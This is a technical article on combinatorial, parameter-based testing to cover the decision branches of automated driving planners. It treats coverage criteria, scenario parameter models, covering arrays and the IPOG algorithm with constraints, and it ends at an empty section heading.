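# Parameter-combination testing for covering the decision branches of automated driving systems

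## Decision paths in a driving system and what it means to cover them

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without continuous human control. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Vocabulary* (2022) limits the term to systems that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, which excludes aids such as cruise control. While driving, the system repeatedly chooses between actions such as following the car ahead, waiting, overtaking or braking. In many systems, conditions in the program code determine these choices, and each choice follows one path through those conditions.

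Testers want the driving system to take every decision path at least once. To achieve this with parameter-combination testing, they describe simulated traffic by a few parameters, such as the speed of the car ahead and the state of the road, and combine the parameters' values according to a plan. They borrow their measure of success from ordinary software testing, where programmers have tracked since the 1960s how much of a program their tests execute.

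### Sense, plan, act

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system using the sense-plan-act model. In the sense stage, software turns measurements from cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, such as lanes, signs and other vehicles. In the plan stage, the planner uses this description and the route to choose the vehicle's next action and compute a trajectory. In the act stage, control software turns the trajectory into steering and braking commands. As the vehicle moves, the sensors take new measurements and the cycle repeats.

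*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides planning further. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, route planning selects the roads, behaviour planning picks an action such as a lane change, and motion planning works out speed and steering angle. The choice between following, waiting, overtaking and braking is part of behaviour planning.

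A traffic situation rarely has a single correct response. Kim and colleagues point out that a system behind a stationary vehicle might wait, change lanes, or borrow the next lane and return. Standards do not prescribe the implementation, so developers choose the conditions for each option themselves, and a tester cannot derive a planner's branches from the traffic situation alone. Some planners have few such branches because they compare candidate trajectories by a cost function. End-to-end designs, which Kapse (2026) compares with modular ones in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, also have few, because a neural network maps sensor input directly to driving commands.

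### A toy planner

The running example is an invented planner for one situation, in which the ego vehicle (the one the system under test drives) comes up behind another car in its lane.

```
if car_ahead is at_ego_speed:            follow
else if gap is short and road is wet:    brake hard
else if junction is near:                wait behind
else if left_lane is free:               overtake
else:                                    wait for the lane
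```

The planner checks the conditions from top to bottom and carries out the action paired with the first one that is true. If there is a slow car ahead, the gap is short and the road is wet, it brakes hard even if the left lane is free, because it never reaches the lane check.

A branch is one possible outcome of a condition. Treated as a single choice, the chain has five branches, one per action. A decision path is the sequence of branches from the perceived situation to the chosen action. On the path to overtaking, for example, three checks fail and the fourth succeeds.

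Five parameters describe the situation: the car ahead (stopped, slow, at ego speed), the gap (short, long), the left lane (free, occupied), the junction (near, far) and the road (dry, wet). That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and more of them lead to some of the five branches than to others.

| Action | Combinations that lead to it | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 16 | car at ego speed, long gap, dry road, junction far, lane free |
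| Brake hard | 8 | slow car, short gap, wet road, junction far, lane free |
| Wait behind | 12 | stopped car, short gap, dry road, junction near, lane free |
| Overtake | 6 | slow car, long gap, wet road, junction far, lane free |
| Wait for the lane | 6 | stopped car, long gap, dry road, junction far, lane occupied |

If the car ahead always drives at the ego vehicle's speed, a tester can try all 16 combinations of the other four parameters and never get past the first branch. Running all 48 combinations would avoid this problem, but realistic traffic descriptions have far too many combinations to run them all.

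### What the tester sets and what the planner computes

The five quantities above are scenario parameters, which the tester sets as part of the test situation. A planner parameter is a number inside the planner that shapes its decisions. A working version of the toy planner would need one to tell short gaps from long ones, such as a threshold of 20 metres, and its developers would choose that number. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction for an industrial planner. Its scenario contains the map, the ego vehicle's initial state and destination, and the other objects on the road. The system designer sets the planner's weights for aspects such as safety and comfort.

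Planner parameters can make a branch unreachable. Kim and colleagues tested Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system whose planner is a hierarchy of situations, stages and tasks. For certain right turns at traffic lights, the planner is meant to make the vehicle stop, creep forward and then drive through, but it skips the creeping stage if the vehicle moves off faster than a fixed threshold. With the configured vehicle settings, the speed always exceeded the threshold, so the configuration, rather than a lack of variety in the traffic, left the decisions in the creeping stage with zero coverage.

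Even when a branch is reachable, the tester controls the planner's conditions only indirectly, because the planner relies on what the perception software detects in the traffic the tester sets up. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, the system did not reliably detect a stopped car ahead until it was about 20 metres away, so until then the planner was working from a scene that differed from the one the tester had built. Testers can remove this source of error by having the simulator, instead of the perception software, supply the positions of objects. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) recommend this in *ComOpT* for testing prediction and planning in isolation.

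Time also passes between the start of a test and the planner's later decisions, and no simulator setting removes it. The planner's earlier actions therefore help determine which conditions arise later. For example, a test may start with the ego vehicle 60 metres behind a slow car, but if the planner slows down early, the gap never becomes short and the brake-hard condition never holds. Laurent and colleagues accordingly assume that testers do not generally know which scenarios lead to a given decision. They regard coverage of traffic situations as necessary, but it does not guarantee coverage of what the planner can do.

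### Abstract and concrete scenarios

Each of the 48 combinations is an abstract scenario, which gives value classes such as "short gap" instead of exact numbers. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it. For example, "slow car, short gap, wet road, junction far, lane free" might become a car at 30 km/h, 12 metres ahead of an ego vehicle at 50 km/h, with a set amount of water on the road and the junction 400 metres away. Many other concrete scenarios would fit the same combination. Li and colleagues convert abstract scenarios to concrete ones with a table of ranges. Their class "cloudy" limits the simulator's cloudiness setting to between 0.3 and 1.0 and its rain setting to between 0.0 and 0.1. The tool mostly picks values at random within the ranges.

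Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of scenario: functional scenarios in words, logical scenarios with parameter ranges, and concrete scenarios with single values. Abstract scenarios came later, as formal descriptions between the functional and logical levels. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, define them by formulas of temporal logic, while *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) treats them as the machine-readable version of functional scenarios. Combination testing uses a simpler description, with one class for each parameter.

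"Concrete" also has more than one meaning. *Terms and definitions*, part of ASAM's OpenSCENARIO standard for describing scenarios, requires a concrete scenario to have a fixed value for every parameter and variable at every point in time. Taken strictly, only a finished run meets that requirement, because the ego vehicle's movement is part of the scenario. Neurohr and colleagues therefore distinguish the finished run from the specification that the tester writes beforehand. The specification fixes the starting scene, and the vehicle models determine the rest.

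Li and colleagues view an abstract scenario as an equivalence class, and a tester who runs one or two members of the class assumes that the others will behave the same way. That assumption can be wrong. For example, if the tester counts every gap under 20 metres as short while the planner's threshold is 15 metres, a test at 18 metres is labelled "short gap" but takes the long-gap branch.

### Four ways to count

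A second piece of pseudocode, which sets a target speed, separates the usual coverage criteria better than the toy planner does.

```
speed = limit
if gap is short and road is wet:
    speed = limit / 2
if junction is near:
    speed = min(speed, 30)
```

Each expression after an `if` is a decision, and its elementary parts, such as "road is wet", are conditions. The definitions below follow *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for aviation software.

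**Statement coverage** requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. Here, one test with a short gap, a wet road and a nearby junction is enough, but it doesn't check what happens when either decision is false.

**Decision coverage**, which many testers call branch coverage, requires every decision to take every possible outcome. The fragment has two decisions with four outcomes in total. The single test above produces two of them, or 50%, and a second test with a long gap, a dry road and a distant junction produces the other two. Yet these two tests would not reveal the error if a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", because both conditions of the first decision are true in one test and false in the other.

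**Modified condition/decision coverage** (MC/DC) removes that weakness. In addition to decision coverage, it requires each condition to take both outcomes and the tests to show that each condition independently affects the outcome of its decision. For "gap is short and road is wet", this takes three tests: a short gap on a wet road, a long gap on a wet road, and a short gap on a dry road. The first and second tests differ only in the gap, the first and third differ only in the road, and the outcome changes in both cases. With the mistaken "or", the planner would halve the speed in all three tests instead of only the first.

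A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to cover every combination of its conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite avionics code with more than 36 conditions in one decision. At 100 tests per second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC needs at least 37 tests. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) describes a looser variant, masking MC/DC, which lets several conditions change between two tests if the extra ones cannot influence the outcome. This lowers the minimum to 2√*n*, rounded up, or 12 tests for 36 conditions. The GCC compiler has been able to record this variant since version 14, released in 2024. MC/DC is still expensive. NIST's web page *Autonomous Systems*, citing a NASA study, puts its typical cost at 85% to 90% or more of a software development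 budget.

**Path coverage** requires the tests to take every route through the code from start to end. The fragment has four routes, since either outcome of the first decision can precede either outcome of the second. The two tests for decision coverage take only two of them. For example, neither test combines the short gap and wet road with a distant junction.

The number of paths grows much faster than the number of outcomes. Another two-way decision at the end of the fragment would add two outcomes but double the number of paths. Ten such decisions in a row have 20 outcomes and 1,024 paths; thirty have 60 outcomes and more than a billion paths. Some of these paths will be infeasible because no input produces all the required outcomes together, but usually too many feasible paths remain to run them all.

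The toy planner has few paths because each check that succeeds ends the chain. Its four decisions have eight outcomes but only five paths, and the five tests in the table cover all of them. Those tests also satisfy MC/DC because of the particular values chosen. If the overtaking test used a dry road, all five actions would still occur, but a faulty planner that brakes hard on any wet road, whatever the gap, would also pass.

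This holds for a single pass through the code. A planner runs again in every cycle, and ten cycles of the toy planner allow 5¹⁰ sequences of actions, or nearly ten million. Real traffic would rule out most of them, but the order of actions can still matter. Kim and colleagues found a case in which Apollo recalculated its route just after the front of the vehicle had crossed the line at a stop sign. The planner then classified the situation as ordinary lane following. Only its stop-sign logic could lift the virtual barrier at the line, so the vehicle stayed there permanently. Tests could cover the stop-sign logic and the lane-following logic separately without producing that sequence. Decision coverage is a less demanding target than covering every sequence, and testers can count the decisions they have covered.

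Coverage is also "a measure, not a method or a test", as Hayhurst and colleagues put it, and it measures only the code that exists. Apollo forbids lane changes near intersections, much as the toy planner waits behind when a junction is near. Kim and colleagues saw Apollo remain stopped behind a stopped car near an intersection. Its documentation describes rerouting after a long standstill, but the code did not implement this, so this function had no branches to cover.

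Distance driven does not show how many decision branches a test has covered. A car can drive a million kilometres on dry motorway without ever meeting the condition for hard braking. NIST therefore considers time and distance inadequate measures of how thorough a test is. Menzel and colleagues also consider distance-based validation economically unacceptable for highly automated vehicles.

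## Describing driving situations as a finite set of parameters

A tester who counts covered branches instead of kilometres needs a finite list of situations to run. In real traffic, speeds and gaps vary continuously and nobody can list everything that might appear on a road, so the tester describes traffic with an input parameter model. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define this model as a set of parameters, a finite set of values for each parameter, and a set of constraints that every test must satisfy. A test assigns one value to each parameter. The number of possible tests is the product of the number of values for each parameter, minus the number of tests that violate a constraint. The toy planner's five parameters form such a model, with 48 tests and no constraints.

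### From operating conditions to a table of values

The starting point is the operational design domain, the conditions that developers design the system to handle, such as roads, weather and traffic. *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis*, by Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez, takes its domain from ISO 21448, a standard about risks that come from inadequate functions rather than broken parts. One table in the standard lists twelve factors, including climate (8 values), time of day (4), road shape (16) and the ego vehicle's current manoeuvre (14). These give 169,554,739,200 combinations. Running them all at one simulation per second would take more than 5,000 years, and the table does not yet include speeds or distances.

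A list of factors must be adapted before it can serve as a list of parameters, because a test takes exactly one value of each parameter. The values of "road shape" in the ISO table include curve, downhill and pothole. If road shape were a single parameter with these values, no test could include a pothole on a downhill curve, so the tester would have to split it into curvature, gradient and surface.

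Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner (2023) point out in *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* that how much detail to include depends on the system under test. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) starts from what the vehicle does. It crosses 21 driving behaviours with six layers of operating conditions, and derives the entry conditions of each scenario family from the event that triggers the behaviour. Starting from behaviour suits branch coverage because, for example, the conditions for overtaking are also the quantities a planner checks before it overtakes.

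Each continuous quantity next needs an interval of permitted values. ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Scenario evaluation and test case generation* (2025), suggests sources for the limits of these intervals, such as traffic monitoring, accident and insurance data, maps and expert knowledge. Combination testing needs a finite set of values, so the tester divides each interval into classes and picks one or more values from each class. The result for the toy planner, with the ego vehicle at 50 km/h, might look like this:

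| Parameter | Classes | Test values |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | stopped; slow (below 45 km/h); at ego speed (45 to 50 km/h) | 0, 30 and 50 km/h |
| Gap | short (5 to 40 m); long (40 to 150 m) | 35 and 100 m |
| Left lane | free; occupied | free, occupied |
| Junction | near (up to 100 m); far (100 to 500 m) | 50 and 400 m |
| Road | dry; wet | no water, 2 mm of water |

Testers usually add boundary values, which lie at the edge of a class or just to either side of it. These catch small mistakes, such as writing "less than" instead of "at most". Values at the edges of the operational design domain are also worth testing. ISO 34505 notes that, for some attributes, scenarios there are more critical than those further inside.

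Knowing when to stop splitting is harder. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes a "uniformity hypothesis" as the stopping criterion. For branch coverage, a natural version is that each condition in the planner should have the same outcome for all values in a class.

Finally, constraints exclude combinations that cannot occur or that lie outside the system's intended use. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues built a ten-parameter model of a child crossing at an intersection, with 11,520 combinations. Their example constraint, that a wet or icy street always reflects light, removed 2,304 of these, a fifth of the total.

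A constraint can also remove too much. For example, a rule that excludes heavy rain on a dry road would exclude driving into a tunnel during a storm. In the toy model, a tester might exclude short gaps behind slower cars because a good driver would never get into that position. This would remove all eight combinations that lead to hard braking. Madala and colleagues recommend analysing infeasible combinations as well, because these may reveal unknown safety problems.

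### Converting an ontology into a parameter model

Writing the table and its constraints by hand becomes error-prone when there are dozens of parameters. *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions* (Li, Tao and Wotawa, 2020) describes how to generate both automatically from an ontology, a formal description of concepts, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, "pedestrian" is a concept, "start speed" is one of its attributes, and "is part of" is a relation between a pedestrian and a scene.

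Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, applied the method to automatic emergency braking. They took the scenarios and value ranges from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European car safety assessment programme. At the top of their ontology is a scene with one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians. The conversion then works from the parts of the scene upwards:

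1. Each attribute of a concept becomes a parameter with the same values.
2. If a scene can contain several instances of a concept, the algorithm creates a set of parameters for each one, up to the maximum. Two possible pedestrians give `pedestrian_1_start_speed` and `pedestrian_2_start_speed`.
3. Parameters of instances that may be absent receive an additional empty value, NULL.
4. The algorithm adds constraints that link the empty values to the number of instances, and others that rule out, for example, two pedestrians in the same place.
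5. The concept above takes over all these parameters, values and constraints and adds its own, until the algorithm reaches the top.

If the scene contains one pedestrian, every value of the second must be empty. With slightly simplified names, the constraint is:

```
number_of_pedestrians = 1  =>
      pedestrian_2_start_speed  = NULL
  and pedestrian_2_target_speed = NULL
  and pedestrian_2_rate         = NULL
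  and pedestrian_2_offset_s     = NULL
  and pedestrian_2_offset_t     = NULL
  and pedestrian_2_type         = NULL
  and pedestrian_2_direction    = NULL
```

Without a constraint that allows a walking direction only when a pedestrian is present, a test could assign a direction to a pedestrian who isn't there, and the tester would count combinations with that direction as covered. Wotawa (2022), in *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions*, reports 39 parameters and 42 constraints for an emergency-braking model.

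Li, Tao and Wotawa compare two conversion algorithms on ontologies of different sizes. Size matters because the number of tests grows very quickly under a simpler approach, which generates finished tests for each lower concept and treats each test as a single value of the concept above. Ten tests for one pedestrian could become 100 for a pair, and 10,000 one level higher if two such pairs can occur. Passing the parameters themselves upwards, as in step 5, avoids this growth.

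The conversion copies the values of each attribute unchanged. If the ontology splits the gap at the wrong distance, the parameter model will contain the same mistake.

### Choosing parameters and reducing their combinations

Every additional parameter multiplies the number of combinations, so testers look for parameters they can leave out. In *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Grosse, Molin and colleagues (2025) used sensitivity analysis to guide this choice, estimating how strongly each parameter affects the criticality of a scenario. They combined it with specification-based and optimisation-based test generation, and tried the method in a highway case study with three search-based scenario generators. Reducing the uncertainty that the parameters introduce made some generators, but not all, better at finding critical scenarios, and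 the inputs remained diverse.

One common way to measure this influence is a variance-based index, which *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes* computes with a fast statistical model in place of the simulator. For a parameter *X* and an outcome *Y*, the basic index is

*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*),

the share of the outcome's variance that *X* explains on its own.

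However, criticality is a risky guide for branch coverage. Suppose a tester runs all 48 combinations of the toy planner and records only whether it brakes hard, as a rough sign of danger. The gap and the road each explain 0.2 of the variance on their own, the car ahead explains 0.1, and the interaction among the three explains the rest. The left lane and the junction explain none. If the tester then fixed the lane as free and the junction as far, the tests would still include all the ways to trigger hard braking, but the planner would never wait behind the car or wait for the lane. To keep those branches, the tester would have to use the planner's chosen action as the outcome of the analysis.

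Madala and colleagues keep all the parameters but reduce the number of combinations. They identify which parameters affect one another and use the size of the largest dependent group as the strength *t* of a covering array. This is a table of tests that contains every combination of values of any *t* parameters. In their small example, weather affects the condition of the road, but neither affects the time of day, so *t* is 2 and the array needs 12 combinations instead of 36. For the twelve factors from ISO 21448, the array has 266 tests at strength 2, 4,032 at strength 3 and 55,075 at strength 4.

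They also simulated a highway scenario in which another car cuts in ahead of an ego vehicle with lane keeping and cruise control. Five parameters gave 640 combinations. The method reduced these to 80, which cut the running time from 225 to 104 minutes. The full set produced 63 collisions and the reduced set 10, but both revealed the same two root causes, which were the ego vehicle's start distances of 800 and 1,000.

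This agreement is weak evidence for the dependency analysis. The cars collided at those two distances whatever the other parameters were, so 16 tests, one per start distance, should have been enough to find the collisions. The researchers had also switched off collision avoidance in both cars.

The same results show the risk of coarse steps. Madala and colleagues varied the start distance from 500 to 2,000 in steps of 100, planning to use finer steps wherever a problem appeared. At 900, the cars narrowly missed each other. With steps of 200 from the same starting point, they would have tested 900 but skipped 800 and 1,000, and would have found no problem to examine with finer steps.

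Madala and colleagues warn that a missed dependency can remove important combinations. A planner can also create dependencies that do not exist in the environment. A wet road does not change the distance to the car ahead, but the toy planner checks both in one condition. For branch coverage, testers should therefore treat parameters as dependent if the code combines them.

### A threshold inside a class

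Suppose the toy planner's developers define a short gap as one below 25 m, but the tester's table puts the boundary at 40 m and uses 35 m for every "short" test. If the planner bases its decision on the starting gap, it treats all these tests as long-gap situations.

| Action | Tests expected from the table | Tests that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 16 | 16 |
| Brake hard | 8 | 0 |
| Wait behind | 12 | 16 |
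| Overtake | 6 | 8 |
| Wait for the lane | 6 | 8 |

The tester has run every combination in the model, but the tests cover only seven of the eight decision outcomes because the planner has never braked hard. It brakes hard only when the gap is below 25 m, and the model uses 35 m to represent every short gap from 5 to 40 m. Adding more parameters or combining more of them would not help as long as 35 m is the only short gap tested. Boundary values at 39 and 41 m would not help either, because both are above 25 m, but a test at 5 m, the lower end of the class, would. Picking a random value between 5 and 40 m for each test makes the problem less likely, but any one test still has a 43% chance of using a gap above 25 m.

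The tester can fix this by reading the threshold from the code or the specification and putting the class boundary there. The tester then has a short class from 5 to 25 m and a long one from 25 m upwards, with extra tests at 24.9, 25 and 25.1 m. If the 40 m boundary matters for another reason, the tester can keep it and use three classes, which increases the number of combinations from 48 to 72.

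Some distance thresholds vary with speed. A planner might define a short gap as less than 1.8 seconds of driving, which is 25 m at 50 km/h but 50 m at 100 km/h. In that case, it is simpler to make the time gap the parameter and calculate the distance for each test. Testers also have to update the classes whenever developers retune the planner.

Qin and colleagues describe combination testing as a black-box method, which needs no knowledge of the program's internal workings. Reading thresholds from the code makes the tests partly dependent on it. If the developers chose 25 m by mistake, the classes will be based on the same mistake, so the expected result of each test should come from the requirements rather than the code.

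### What the model leaves out

The toy planner could pass all 48 tests and still fail to react to a cyclist, because the model has no cyclists. Coverage is measured only over the parameters in the model, so even 100% coverage does not reveal a missing one. Klück and colleagues list completeness as a significant concern in their study, since their ontology contains moving objects but no roads or traffic infrastructure. Testers commonly estimate situational variables from field tests, crash databases and expert knowledge, according to *Assessing safety functionalities in the design and validation of driving automation* by Coppola, D'Aniello and colleagues. These sources help only in part, because all three will miss conditions that nobody has recorded or thought of.

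A team can start from a shared description of driving situations instead of writing its own from scratch. Wotawa points to ASAM's OpenXOntology project and outlines a general ontology that covers roads, traffic infrastructure, road users and the environment. Starting from such an ontology makes a team less likely to overlook a whole category, though a standard list can have gaps too.

Gladisch and colleagues accept that the first model will be incomplete and extend it as they discover new effects. They need not discard old tests when they do, because their tool can build on them. In the intersection example, eight earlier scenarios covered 175 of the 321 valid pairs of values, and 15 new tests covered the rest. A set built from scratch took 21 tests.

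Testers can check the table independently by measuring branch coverage inside the planner. In the threshold example, they would see that the hard-braking branch was never executed and learn that a class or parameter was wrong, even though the table looked complete. They would still not discover the missing cyclist, because coverage measures only the code that exists.

Wiesbrock raises a different objection, that combination tests ignore how often situations occur. For a neural network that detects obstacles, this makes the share of passed tests a poor indicator of its error rate on the road. Wiesbrock therefore attaches probabilities to the classes of the ontology. Gladisch and colleagues are interested in each individual test rather than an aggregate result. The objection matters less for branch coverage, because a rare branch needs a test as much as a common one.

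### From a table row to a test case

A row of the table specifies only an input. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues note in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* that ISO 21448 requires scenario-based testing but doesn't suggest a practical way to do it effectively and efficiently. ISO 34505, published in June 2025, gives a procedure for turning scenarios into test cases. It applies to automated driving systems, those at Level 3 and above on the standard scale of driving automation.

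ISO requires a test case to have an identifier, a test objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results, which serve as pass/fail criteria. The objective may be to check a requirement or to "exercise a particular programmed path", which is the aim of branch coverage. Scenarios must be realisable and written in a well-defined format, such as OpenSCENARIO. Before running the scenarios, testers relate them to the system's requirements and operational design domain, select and prioritise them, and optimise the resulting set of test cases. A team that claims compliance must meet each requirement or explain why it still achieves the corresponding objective. The standard gives recommendations rather than requirements for coverage based on executed test cases.

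For the toy planner, a test case might have the identifier "gap-07" and the objective of taking the hard-braking branch. Its inputs would be the values of the concrete scenario described earlier, with a slow car 12 m ahead on a wet road. The steps would be to start the ego vehicle in a simulator and run it for 20 seconds, and the expected result would be hard braking without a collision. Under ISO 34505, testers also compare the specified test case with the one that ran. If a setup error placed the car ahead at 30 m, the ego vehicle might overtake safely, but the run would not have tested the hard-braking branch.

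## Choosing combinations with covering arrays

Writing a test case for each of the toy planner's 48 combinations would be tedious but possible. Larger models have too many combinations for that, so testers use a covering array, a set of test cases that includes every combination of values for each small group of parameters, but not for all the parameters together.

A covering array of strength *t* for a model with *k* parameters is a table with one column per parameter and one row per test. For any *t* columns, every valid combination of their values appears in at least one row. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, write CAN(*t*, *k*, *v*) for the smallest number of rows such an array can have when every parameter has *v* values. Testing at strength 2 is also called pairwise testing.

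Six rows are enough for a pairwise array of the toy planner:

| Test | Car ahead | Gap | Left lane | Junction | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stopped | short | free | far | wet |
| 2 | stopped | long | occupied | near | dry |
| 3 | slow | short | free | near | dry |
| 4 | slow | long | occupied | far | wet |
| 5 | at ego speed | short | occupied | far | dry |
| 6 | at ego speed | long | free | near | wet |

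In the gap and road columns, for example, short and wet occur together in test 1, long and dry in test 2, short and dry in test 3, and long and wet in test 4. The table contains all 48 pairs of values. The car ahead forms six pairs of values with each of the other four parameters, for a total of 24. Those four parameters form six pairs among themselves, each with four pairs of values, which gives the other 24.

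This check uses *t*-way coverage, which is the number of different valid *t*-parameter combinations in the tests divided by the number that exist. It applies to any set of tests, however the tester chose them. The six tests have 100% 2-way coverage. Their 3-way coverage is 58%, because they contain 60 of the 104 valid combinations of three values (72 with the car ahead and 32 without it). No other six tests could contain more, because each test contains only ten such combinations. Even so, the six tests never make the planner overtake.

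### How many rows an array needs

With *k* parameters of *v* values each, there are C(*k*, *t*) · *v*ᵗ combinations to cover, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* parameters out of *k*. If the parameters have different numbers of values, the tester multiplies the numbers of values within each group of *t* parameters and adds the products.

Without constraints, an array must have at least as many rows as the product of the *t* largest numbers of values. In the toy planner, the car ahead has three values and the gap has two. They form six pairs, and one test can contain only one of them, so no pairwise array has fewer than six rows. At strength 3, this bound is too low:

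| Strength | Combinations to cover | Lower bound | Smallest array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 104 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 112 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

A strength-3 array has to combine each kind of car ahead with every pair of values of the other four parameters. Those parameters have two values each, and covering all their pairs of values takes five tests, so the three kinds of car need 15 tests.

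Adding parameters requires far fewer extra tests than raising the strength. Serra and colleagues restate the known result that, for two-valued parameters and strength 2, *N* tests can cover at most C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) parameters, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Six tests cover all pairs of 10 parameters, which have 1,024 full combinations. Ten tests are enough for 100 parameters and 14 for 1,000. Each of these tenfold increases adds only four tests, because every new test covers one pair of values for every two parameters.

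Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, describe the same growth for covering arrays in general, with the number of tests rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Their example is a device with 20 inputs of ten values each. It has 48,450,000 four-way combinations, and each test covers 4,845 of them, so 10,000 tests would be enough if no combination were repeated. Real arrays cannot avoid repeats, and Kuhn and colleagues expect them to need up to two or three times as many tests.

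The ideal number of tests, *v*ᵗ, also limits how many values each parameter can have when the number of simulations is fixed. With 1,000 simulations, each parameter can have at most 31 values at strength 2, ten at strength 3, five at strength 4 and three at strength 6. A tester who raises the strength therefore has to use coarser classes or run more tests. In Klück and colleagues' braking study, raising the strength increased the suite from 978 to 21,418 tests. The extra tests do not help if a class boundary is in the wrong place, as in the 25 m example.

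### Building an array with IPOG

Finding the smallest array is usually impractical, so most tools produce a reasonably small one. Some, such as AETG, add one test at a time and search for the test that covers the most new combinations. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) notes that finding the best test at each step is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows, and that choosing the best test every time may still not give the smallest array.

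IPOG adds one parameter at a time instead. NIST's test generator ACTS uses this algorithm, and *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing* (2019) outlines its steps:

1. List every combination of the first *t* parameters, one per row.
2. Add a column for the next parameter. Go down the existing rows and give each one the value that covers the most new combinations. This step is called horizontal growth.
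3. If combinations are still missing, add rows for them and leave the irrelevant cells open. This is vertical growth.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every parameter has a column, then fill any open cells.

For the toy planner without the car ahead, IPOG at strength 2 starts with the four combinations of gap and lane, then adds the junction. Near and far cover equally many new pairs in the first row, so this example uses near, the first value listed. The second row, with a short gap and an occupied lane, gets far because far covers two new pairs and near only one. The third row gets far and the fourth near, which covers all the remaining pairs without adding rows.

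The road is harder to fit in. The same rule gives dry, wet, dry and wet, but now a free lane never occurs with a wet road, and an occupied lane never occurs with a dry one. One test cannot have both a free and an occupied lane, so IPOG has to add two rows:

| Test | Gap | Left lane | Junction | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | free | near | dry |
| 2 | short | occupied | far | wet |
| 3 | long | free | far | dry |
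| 4 | long | occupied | near | wet |
| 5 | open | free | open | wet |
| 6 | open | occupied | open | dry |

IPOG can later fill the open cells with other missing pairs instead of adding rows. The result still has one more test than necessary, since five tests can cover all pairs of four two-valued parameters. If IPOG starts with the car ahead and the gap, it fits all five parameters into six rows without vertical growth. That array differs from the one at the start of this section but covers the same 48 pairs.

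How ties are broken affects which tests are generated as well as how many. SEAFOX, a tool for testing industrial controllers, also uses IPOG and takes the first value in a tie. *Can Pairwise Testing Perform Comparably to Manually Handcrafted Testing* (2017) lists this rule among the factors that might affect how well the tests work.

The gap between the tools' test counts and the lower bound is wider on larger models. For ten parameters of ten values each, no pairwise array can have fewer than 100 tests. *SeqTG* (2026) reports 176 tests for IPOG, 170 for Microsoft's PICT, and 151 for its own method, which uses integer programming. If each simulation takes several minutes, running 25 fewer tests than with IPOG may be worth a longer calculation beforehand.

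### What constraints change

Constraints make it harder to list the combinations to cover and to construct each row. Suppose that heavy rain always makes the road wet, and a wet road always reflects light. Together, these rules exclude the pair of heavy rain and a road that doesn't reflect light, although neither rule excludes it alone. If the tester leaves this pair on the list, no array can cover the whole list.

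The same pair can also lead IPOG to create a row during vertical growth that cannot be completed. A row with heavy rain, no reflections and an open cell for the road breaks neither rule, but any value for the road would break one. The algorithm therefore has to check that every unfinished row can still be validly completed. It can skip this check for combinations whose parameters do not occur in any constraint.

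The simple lower bound can also fail when there are constraints. Qin and colleagues state it for constrained models too, but Serra and colleagues give a small counterexample. A driving version has three possible obstacles, of which at most one may be on the road. Each obstacle is either present or absent, so the bound, which is the product of the two largest numbers of values, is four. However, three tests with one obstacle each cover every allowed pair.

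An extra constraint can make the smallest array either longer or shorter. In an example from Serra and colleagues, five on/off parameters need at least six tests. Forbidding one pair of values leaves the minimum at six, forbidding a second reduces it to five, and forbidding a third raises it to six again. Each forbidden pair removes one combination to cover, but it also restricts how the tests can combine the remaining pairs.

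They then compared several methods on 300 random models with 10 to 50 two-valued parameters and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs. Their exact methods, which guarantee the smallest array, often failed to finish within 30 minutes on larger models. Their faster approximate method also sometimes ran out of time, but when it found an array, it never produced more rows than the established tools. These results may not apply directly to driving models, which usually have parameters with more than two values.

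Preprocessing proved 76 of the 300 models infeasible, yet the generator ACTS returned arrays for all of them. Checking finished rows against the constraints is easy, and testers should do it before simulating the rows.

### How much strength is enough

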